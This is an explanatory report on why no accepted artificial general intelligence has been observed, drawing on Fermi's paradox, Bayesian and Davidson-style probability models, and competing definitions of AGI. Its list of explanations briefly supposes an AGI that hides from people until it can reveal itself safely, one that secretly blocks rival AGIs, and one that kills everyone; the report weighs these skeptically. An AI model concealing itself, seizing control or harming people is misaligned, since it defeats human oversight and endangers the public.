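# The AGI Fermi paradox: why artificial general intelligence has not been observed, and the proposed explanations

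## The question and its model, Fermi's paradox

The AGI Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if computers are already powerful enough for one. As a working definition, AGI is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. People disagree about where the threshold lies, and some think AI systems have already crossed it. The name comes from the Fermi paradox in astronomy, which is that nobody has seen an alien civilisation, despite arguments that they should be common and visible. Similarly, no system generally accepted as AGI has appeared, an absence this report calls "the silence".

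### From a lunch to a paradox

Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first nuclear reactor, never published anything about extraterrestrials, according to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*. We know only of a remark he made over lunch at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In 1984 Eric Jones, who worked there, worried that the story was turning into legend and wrote to Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, the three physicists who had been at the lunch. He printed their letters in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985).

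The letters agree on the main point. Konopinski remembered that on the walk to lunch the group had talked about flying saucers and a cartoon in *The New Yorker* that showed little green men carrying New York's missing trash cans off to their ship. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it explained both the saucer reports and the missing cans. Later, at the table, he suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

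They disagreed about the year of the lunch. Teller thought it was probably before 1950, and York leaned towards 1951. The cartoon, which the magazine printed on 20 May 1950, more or less settles it. Once Jones had tracked it down, Konopinski was certain that the lunch took place that summer, when the joke was still fresh.

Only York remembered Fermi going any further. In York's account, Fermi worked through the probabilities that a planet is like Earth, that life arises on such a planet, that something like humans follows, and that high technology appears and lasts. Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. He then suggested why they might not have: interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. York told Jones that he was hazy about these last remarks and that Jones should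 probably discount them. Teller remembered no calculation, only a comment or two about how far away the nearest extraterrestrials might be.

Fermi asked the question, but the paradox is mostly the work of others. *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) treats their histories separately and finds the paradox's much harder to trace. Michael Hart took an important step in 1975 when he argued, in Jones's summary, that an advanced civilisation could travel between the stars and that its settlers would fill the Galaxy in a few million years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in roughly a million years, and stops to settle and build new ships would multiply that by some modest factor. The Galaxy also has between 100 and 400 billion stars, the range given in North Coast Journal's *The Great Silence*, so there are many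 places where a civilisation could have started. It is more than ten billion years old, and on this reasoning a single civilisation with a head start of even one per cent of that age should have been here already.

Hart concluded that there are no extraterrestrials. The cosmologist Frank Tipler developed the argument further in 1980, according to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" I*. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a new paper by the astronomer David Kipping that extends the argument from one galaxy to the wider universe, with self-reproducing machines spreading through it.

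Fermi's paradox, though not strictly a contradiction, consists of several plausible premises (many stars, plenty of time, feasible travel, and somebody who wants to go) and an observation that doesn't fit them all, so at least one premise must be false. In York's account, Fermi was willing to give up the feasibility of travel, the wish to travel, or the survival of the travellers. Hart accepted that travel was feasible and rejected the existence of aliens. The observation alone doesn't show who is right.

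### Where are the AGIs?

The short post *AGI Fermi Paradox* (2024) applied Fermi's question to AGI. It appeared under the username jrincayc on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. The author is almost certainly Josh Cogliati, since the essay *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (2025) is both on Cogliati's blog and among jrincayc's posts.

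Cogliati came to the question through safety engineering. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, he observed that people can handle uranium safely because there is a field devoted to how much of it is too much, and that no such field exists for computers. He wanted something like a function that takes a machine's design, speed and memory and the time available, and returns whether an AGI could take off on it. He guessed that any of the ten fastest supercomputers could run a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that is right, and if weaker machines are enough for an AGI that is not superintelligent, then sufficient computers have existed for more than a decade, and we need to explain why no AGI has been observed.

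Spelled out, the argument of the 2024 post goes like this:

1. Existing computers are powerful enough for AGI.
2. If they are, then by now somebody should have built one and other people should have noticed.
3. Nobody has noticed one.

Cogliati argues only for the first step. He leaves the second unstated, although his argument depends heavily on it, because a machine that could run a program is useless without the program. He supports the first step by claiming that IBM's Watson computer of 2011 could have trained an early large language model (a system trained on text to predict what comes next), and that the world's fastest supercomputer could probably emulate a human brain directly.

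Comparisons like these measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second. A computer that does a thousand billion FLOP/s takes a thousand seconds to finish a job of a million billion FLOP, if it has enough memory for the job.

The post then lists five explanations for the silence:

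1. Nobody has managed to program an AGI yet. Cogliati says only that this is "certainly possible".
2. AGIs exist and are hiding. One might be waiting until it is powerful enough to reveal itself safely, or it might want to avoid a panic. In another version people have noticed it and taken it for something else, such as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
3. Something outside prevents AGI. The culprit might be a hidden AGI that wants no competitors, or extraterrestrials who consider AGI dangerous. Or the world might be a simulation whose operators don't want to pay for the computation that an AGI would need.
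4. AGI is so deadly that it kills everyone who would have seen it. People would then only ever find themselves in worlds where AGI had failed to appear, in the way that only survivors get to tell stories about shipwrecks.
5. Computers are not powerful enough after all, or not powerful enough to make AGI easy to create.

These explanations challenge different parts of the argument. The last one rejects its first step. "Nobody has programmed it" accepts the hardware claim but denies that AGI follows from hardware alone. If AGI is hiding, it may already exist and observers have missed it. The list only touches on another explanation, in the remark about the botnet, which is that people have already observed AGI and are arguing about what to call it. Leaving this out was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to justify now.

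Cogliati doesn't rank the five, but his other writing suggests which he favors. In the earlier post, he asked why no AGI had appeared after a decade of sufficient hardware. He answered that people had learned more about AI in the meantime, and that if AGI had killed everyone, no one would be left to ask. In a later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, he still holds that a high-end personal computer can probably run AGI.

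The post drew one reply. The commenter wrote that the reason humans haven't created AGI is "very clearly just that humans haven't yet been able to create AGI". Intelligence was proving easier to create than many had thought, the commenter said, but it still wasn't simple, and people were working hard on it. The commenter thought a secret success was very unlikely because the public advances had taken so much expertise and computing power.

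"Nobody has built AGI" is hard to fault as a description of 2024, but it explains little. It comes close to restating that AGI has not been observed, and it only starts to explain why when combined with an account of what the builders were missing.

The commenter went some way towards that by granting that computers were probably fast enough to run an optimally efficient AGI, while denying that they were fast enough to make creating one easy. The phrase "powerful enough" doesn't distinguish between the two. Training is the one-off computation that produces a model, and running is the computation that each use of the model takes. Training can take far more, so an ordinary laptop can run language models that it could not have trained in a human lifetime. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes assumes that somebody already knows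 how to build a human-level AGI and asks only what it would take to run it. Before any training, researchers also have to find a method worth training, and a computer that could easily run an AGI could be far too slow for that search and its failed attempts.

The reply also separated two questions that the title combines. Cogliati was asking about AGI made by humans. The commenter had expected a post about AGI made by other civilisations, and found it more interesting to ask why, if such machines are possible, none has spread as far as Earth. Cogliati agreed that this was also a good question. Articles such as Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* have brought the idea that aliens would mostly be machines to a wider public. The two questions call for different evidence, because the first is about what laboratories on Earth have managed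 to do in a few decades and the second is about what could have happened around billions of stars over billions of years.

### Weighing an absence

All five explanations fit the silence, which makes it tempting to pick the one that sounds best. Bayes's rule is the standard way of being more careful. It begins with a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

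$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

where P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior. The bottom line is the total probability of seeing the evidence, whether H is true or not.

A speech from 1942 makes a good example, because it too is about something that failed to happen. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, was testifying at the congressional hearings that preceded the mass removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. California had seen no sabotage since the war began. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", since it convinced him that the saboteurs were biding their time. (Cogliati, commenting as jrincayc, once dug out the full passage for another discussion.)

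Put some invented numbers on it. Say the prior probability of an organised sabotage ring is 20%, and that such a ring would have kept quiet for those first weeks with a probability of 50%. If there is no ring, quiet is certain. Then the posterior is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 11\%$$

So the quiet should have made Warren less worried. Suppose instead that the saboteurs are extremely disciplined and have a 95% probability of keeping quiet. The posterior is then 0.19 divided by 0.99, or about 19%, close to the initial 20%. The quiet can't push the probability above 20%, because it would have to be more likely with a ring than without one, and without one it is certain.

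Much the same reasoning applies to the silence about AGI. Anyone would expect silence if nobody has programmed an AGI, or if one exists and is very good at hiding. Silence is nearly as likely in one case as in the other, so it barely changes the odds between them. Somebody who thought the first a thousand times more probable beforehand should think roughly the same afterwards. The silence does count heavily against an AGI that works in the open and that everybody would recognise, but nobody was proposing that.

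The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the priors, which the rule doesn't supply. Pedro (2023), in *Non-informative priors vs. Fermi Paradox and Artificial General Intelligence*, stresses that Bayesian reasoning always needs a prior and that no prior is best for every case. Two people with different priors can apply the rule correctly to the same silence and still disagree about simulations or hidden machines.

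Further progress requires evidence that favors some explanations over others, and Cogliati's one-page post, with one reply and his answer to it, contains little. Most of the useful evidence comes from people who were studying a single part of the problem, often without Fermi's paradox in mind: how much computation a brain does, how fast AI methods improve, whether a large computing project can stay secret, and what survivors can infer from having survived.

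## How far the comparison with aliens holds

Cogliati's argument treats building an AGI and finding out about it as a single step, though either could fail without the other. With the two pulled apart, it has four premises:

1. The hardware suffices for AGI.
2. Given sufficient hardware and the effort people have made, AGI would probably exist by now.
3. If it existed, we would know.
4. We know of none.

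The first three statements make it likely that we know of an AGI, but the fourth is that we don't. This is surprising rather than contradictory because of the word "probably".

If computers are too weak for AGI, the first premise is false. Three other explanations contradict the claim that AGI should exist by now: nobody has programmed one, something outside is preventing it, or, in Cogliati's milder claim, computers aren't powerful enough to make creating one easy. If an AGI exists but is hiding, only the claim that we would know about it is false. If a hidden AGI is doing the preventing, we are wrong both that AGI should exist by now and that we would know about it.

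The deadly AGI explanation is unusual. Somebody who believes it can accept that AGI was likely to exist by now, but not that we would know about it, because no humans survive wherever AGI exists. All five explanations are consistent with the premise that we know of no AGI, unless the botnet is an AGI that we have seen and misnamed.

### Hart's argument and Tipler's machines

The argument about aliens has the same form. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He expected any spacefaring species to have already settled the Galaxy, so he concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist."

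Hart knew that this argument skipped over other possibilities, and he spent most of the paper on four kinds of rival explanation. One is that space travel is infeasible. Hart calculated that a ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light and slow down again by carrying about nine times its own weight in hydrogen for nuclear fusion, which he thought modest. Another is that aliens have not had time to get here. But settlers would cross the Galaxy so quickly that, for this to be true, they must have set out within the last two million years of its roughly 10-billion-year history, which Hart called a remarkable coincidence.

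Perhaps aliens prefer contemplation to travel, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve, or blow themselves up before they can get here. Hart replied that any such reason would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history, so a mechanism that works 90% of the time isn't enough. He made much the same objection to the last kind of explanation, that aliens visited long ago and left, because it would also have to explain why no others came and stayed.

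Tipler's 1980 version of the argument replaced the settlers with machines. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, quotes his description of "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level". Tipler said that such a machine, launched on a kind of rocket that already existed, could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. His argument about aliens therefore depended on AGI being possible, and he took the absence of alien AGIs as evidence that there were no aliens to build them.

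Gray finds neither version convincing. He points out that the argument that aliens would have colonised the Galaxy assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that the settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and that the settlement would last for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions might be false. He also thinks people overestimate how thoroughly anyone has looked, and notes that two hundred years ago one could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) supports Hart. It re-examines his replies with almost forty more years of astrophysics and finds it plausible that if any spacefaring aliens exist, some should span whole galaxies.

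Gray is right that the assumptions are unproven. Hart's point about exceptions is still good, but it is the part of his argument that applies least well to AGI.

### One planet and seventy years

Hart's argument relies on there being many civilisations. *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on how civilisations might spread between galaxies, gives a typical version: if only one suitable world in a billion produced intelligence, the Milky Way would still have hundreds of intelligent species, most of them probably well ahead of us because Earth formed late. If there are a hundred species and each has a 90% chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With a single species, it would be 90%.

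AGI has had one planet and about 70 years in which to appear, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, usually treated as the start of AI as a field. Many laboratories work on AI, but they are not independent trials, because they read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire each other's staff. A single idea that all of them lack could explain why none has built AGI. Hart's objection does apply to explanations that require a separate success at every laboratory. If twenty laboratories had AGI, and each had a 90% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that none would leak is only about 12%.

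Lack of time, one of the rivals to Hart's explanation, is the obvious reason AGI hasn't been observed, though it was a bad explanation for aliens because it needed a coincidence of one part in thousands. If Cogliati is right that Watson was powerful enough for AGI, sufficient hardware has existed since 2011, and it isn't remarkable for an invention to take more than fifteen years after adequate parts become available.

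The absence of a technology usually isn't a paradox. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists eleven ambitious research efforts that eventually succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. About half of them took longer than AI has had, and the list excludes efforts that failed or are still under way. A technology's absence becomes puzzling when people have the parts, the motive and the knowledge to build it. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, but not how to build it.

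### Replacing guesses with ranges

Even for aliens, the paradox may come from a mistake in handling uncertainty. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, examine the Drake equation, the standard way to estimate the number N of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here R<sub>*</sub> is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Several of these values are uncertain by more than a factor of a thousand, yet people usually multiply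 one best guess for each.

A toy example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation around any one star, and that all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10<sup>-44</sup>, so an empty galaxy would be a paradox.

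Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the factors together, and repeated this many times. They got an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations per galaxy, mostly because a minority of the simulated galaxies had very many. The paradox came from treating every factor as if it were known to be 0.1.

They then drew each factor at random from published estimates. N was below 1 in 30% of cases, even though its average was 53 million, and in 10% of cases it was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. With the researchers' own ranges, these figures rose to 52% and 38%. The start of life contributed the most uncertainty, which they put at tens of orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, they found a 41% chance that N is below 1.

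Taking the absence of visible aliens into account raises the estimated chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe from 38% to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from listening to nearby stars and hearing nothing, which changes the estimate little. The high ends come from the observation that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy.

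One can dispute the very wide range for the start of life, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since resampling other people's estimates gives 30% without it. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. It simulates 100,000 combinations of assumptions and finds that those that resolve the paradox heavily favour planets that stay lifeless, or stuck with primitive life, for a very long time. These combinations form a continuum with no distinct clusters, so our failure to observe aliens may not have a single distinct cause that a list of explanations could include.

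The same reasoning applies to AGI, because the argument that it should have appeared by now also relies on best guesses. These include how much computation AGI needs, which is very uncertain, and how much research it takes to find a method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is sure the research takes 50 years. If there is no AGI by year 70, they have a paradox. But if 50 years is only their middle guess, and they spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 500 years, they should have given a 43% chance to there being no AGI by year 70. As in the toy galaxy, the paradox comes from treating a best guess as certain.

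Pedro argues that the uncertainty that resolves Fermi's paradox also leaves it unclear whether the path to a human-like AI is likely, but he doesn't estimate how unlikely it might be. The AGI puzzle is also weaker than the one about aliens. In astronomy, billions of stars turn a little overconfidence into a probability with 43 zeros after the decimal point. AGI has no such multiplier, so overconfidence would not produce a paradox on that scale.

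### How surprising are seventy years of failure?

Davidson gives a better estimate in his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AGI might arrive. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, which is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI hadn't arrived.

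The classic tool is Laplace's rule of succession, applied here by treating each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), as if you had seen one success and one failure before you began. For AGI this is far too optimistic at the start, because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years.

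Davidson's repair is to keep the one imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. Call the chance of success in the first year f. The number of imaginary failures is then β = 1/f − 1, and after n real failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(β + 1 + n). To get the chance of no success in n years, multiply together the chances of failing in each:

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\times\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}\times\cdots\times\frac{\beta+n-1}{\beta+n}=\frac{\beta}{\beta+n}=\frac{1/f-1}{1/f-1+n}$$

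Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Davidson's central value for f is 1/300, which makes β equal to 299. The probability of no AGI in 70 years is then 299/369, or about 81%, so on these assumptions we should have expected not to see AGI in that time.

The result depends on f, though less than one might fear:

| Chance of AGI in the first year (f) | Chance of no AGI in 70 years | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures |
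|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 1 in 72 |
| 1/50 | 41% | 1 in 120 |
| 1/100 | 59% | 1 in 170 |
| 1/300 | 81% | 1 in 370 |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 1 in 1,070 |

Davidson favors values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify. He bases this on comparisons. One is with ambitious research efforts, which have a good record that he discounts because people remember the successes. This gives AGI about a 25% chance within a century, or f = 1/300. Another is with notable open mathematical conjectures, which each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled per year. He admits that all of these comparisons are weak, especially the mathematical one.

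Cogliati could reply that most of those seventy years don't count, because the computers were too slow. That is fair, and it allows a higher f, but it helps less than it seems to because it also leaves fewer years without AGI to explain. If we start counting with Watson in 2011, only about fifteen years have passed. Even somebody who gave the builders a 10% chance of success in the first of those years should have given a 9/24, or 38%, chance to fifteen years without AGI.

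Davidson also concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against it arriving soon. If you began with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise used his model's central numbers, the failures up to 2020 would raise that belief only to 23%. His overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that the chance of success changes from year to year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when much of the groundwork was missing. Davidson agrees, and tries versions of the model in which researchers have to complete several tasks, sometimes in order. After a few decades, their estimates are mostly within a factor of two of the simple model's. A lower chance of success early on also makes the absence of AGI in those decades even less surprising.

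Recent years should perhaps count for more, however, because there are far more researchers and far larger computers now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computation used for the largest AI system. With his middling assumptions, the failures up to 2020 then raise a 20% belief that AGI is impossible to 28% or 29%. By Bayes's rule, this implies that AGI, if possible, had a little over a 60% chance of not appearing by then. His most aggressive version with computation raises the belief to 50%, which implies a chance of 25% and would make the absence of AGI mildly surprising, but hardly a paradox.

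Other critics object to f itself. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report published by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, notes that the framework depends heavily on this one number and that the choice of comparisons is very subjective. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide thought that a "first trial" wasn't clearly defined and had no sensible probability, and called the model useless. This seems largely right as a criticism of precise forecasts. But to judge whether the absence of AGI is surprising, we only need to know that f wasn't large, and few people would say that the Dartmouth researchers had even a 1 in 50 chance of finishing within a year.

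A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that as AI gets closer, more people wonder when it will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks will do so within the last doubling, so a typical asker should expect AGI sooner than Davidson's model suggests. The argument assumes you are a random draw from everyone who ever asks, including people who haven't asked yet. That assumption is controversial, and people who asked in the 1960s would have reached the same conclusion and been wrong.

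The model's largest omission is what we know about AI itself. Its only evidence about results is whether AGI has arrived. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because the systems of the day were so far from AGI. With the systems of late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low. The model is therefore a reasonable gauge of how surprising the absence of AGI is, but a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

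### When an explanation gains

Sandberg and colleagues remark that people entertain many hypotheses about hidden or self-destroying aliens because they would explain the empty sky, not because they are plausible for other reasons. The same temptation exists with AGI, but the numbers above show that a hypothesis gains little support from explaining why AGI has not been observed.

An explanation that guarantees silence, such as a flawless preventer, gains little support from the silence over the ordinary explanation that people are trying and haven't succeeded. On Davidson's central numbers, silence has an 81% chance under the ordinary explanation, so it favors the preventer by a factor of 1/0.81, or about 1.2. Odds of 1,000 to one on the ordinary explanation would fall only to 810 to one. Even if that chance of silence were only 25%, the factor would be just 4. In the toy galaxy with best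 guesses, an explanation that guaranteed emptiness would have gained a factor of more than 10<sup>43</sup>, enough to make almost any strange idea about aliens worth considering. With ranges in place of the guesses, the factor falls below 5.

The silence isn't the only evidence, since people have also watched AI develop, through published methods, larger computers and systems that improve from year to year. For two explanations A and B, Bayes's rule then takes this form:

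$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{evidence})}{P(B \mid \text{evidence})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{silence and visible progress} \mid A)}{P(\text{silence and visible progress} \mid B)}$$

The evidence supports one explanation over its rivals only if that explanation makes the combination of no observed AGI and the visible course of AI progress more likely than the rivals do. This support matters only if the explanation was plausible to begin with.

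Adding details to the preventer hypothesis can make it fit the evidence better, but a lower prior offsets the gain in likelihood. For example, steady progress is what one would expect if a preventer let through everything short of AGI, but a preventer with exactly that policy is less probable beforehand than a preventer of some kind.

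## Whether AGI has already been observed

The premise that we know of no AGI needed no defence when Cogliati wrote his post in 2024, but by late 2026 several prominent people were denying it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In November Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, went further and said that superintelligence had arrived (NDTV, 2026).

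The broadcaster CNA reported in September that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to say that anyone has achieved AGI. These people can all use the same public models, so they disagree mostly about what the term means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

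### What would count

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that could be used in place of a human mind in nearly any operation. Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's looser definition required a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but not to match a person. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he still thinks the human level is "an arbitrary point".

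By a definition that loose, AGI is several years old. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that it had arrived. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were not very good. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He argues that predicting the next word of a text takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can attempt almost anything you ask. In people, language and reasoning can be separate, since some patients who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music. He replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly.

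OpenAI's charter uses a stricter definition of AGI, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that work includes nursing and plumbing. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore start or stop meeting the definition as those conditions change, even if the system itself stays the same.

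Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework grades general systems by how they compare with skilled adults, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The framework doesn't require physical abilities, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes. Chatbots from around 2024 were only Emerging AGI. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, most earlier ideas of AGI correspond best to the "Competent" level, so a system rated Emerging AGI may not be AGI in the earlier sense.

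The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg proposes a two-part test for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a suite of all the typical human tasks. Teams of people then get full access to its workings and spend months looking for a weak point, and it passes if they find none. The second part guards against developers training a system for a fixed list of tasks.

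The strictest definition in wide use comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". He included the ability to invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical intelligence such as that of elite athletes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, shares this definition and says AGI is not even close.

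Nobody alive meets Hassabis's standard, because it combines the best that different people have done. It is a reasonable research goal, but a system could be more capable than any living person and still not count as AGI.

### A definition with a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace the argument with a measurement. They informally define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed to classify human mental abilities, using more than a century of data on which test results correlate. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and built ten domains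 from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. Within a domain the points go to specific abilities, which anyone can check with tasks adapted from tests for people. Two OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
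| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage attracted the most attention. Tasks in that domain include summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Office workers do such tasks with little thought. But memory storage accounts for only 10 of GPT-5's 43 missing points, and the other 33 are spread over seven domains.

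GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, because the equal weights are a choice and adding up the domains hides how much they depend on one another. A system that got zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90% but couldn't learn a new job. The scheme can also be too strict. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

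Burnell and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg, have since proposed a similar scheme that compares AI systems with people. They list ten faculties, such as learning, attention and social cognition. Their plan is to give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. They don't combine the results into a total score, so strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another. When they published the plan in March 2026, several of the faculties still lacked good tests, and they named metacognition (knowing what you know), attention, learning and social cognition as the large gaps.

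### The case that it is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. The four researchers work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. Erika Johnson explains their argument in a university article.

They begin with what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It doesn't require mastery of everything, because no individual has that. It doesn't have to work the way a human brain does, and it doesn't have to exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. Once these demands are gone, Chen and colleagues judge machines the way we judge each other, by piling up evidence. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

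1. The Turing-test tier takes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier takes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues thought the best language models had already reached the first two tiers. In a direct test of the first tier, other researchers at San Diego reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Hardly any people reach the third tier, so reaching it can't be required for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues conclude that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

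They answer the usual objections by comparing models with people. Models make things up, but people also have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it is weaker against the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found. Although no person can do everything, nearly everyone can remember yesterday and build on it. Chen and colleagues could correctly reply that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. But such people usually can't hold down a demanding job, and "can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do" is a claim about what a system can do. The argument therefore supports the claim that language models are intelligent better than it supports the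 claim that they can take over all of a person's mental work.

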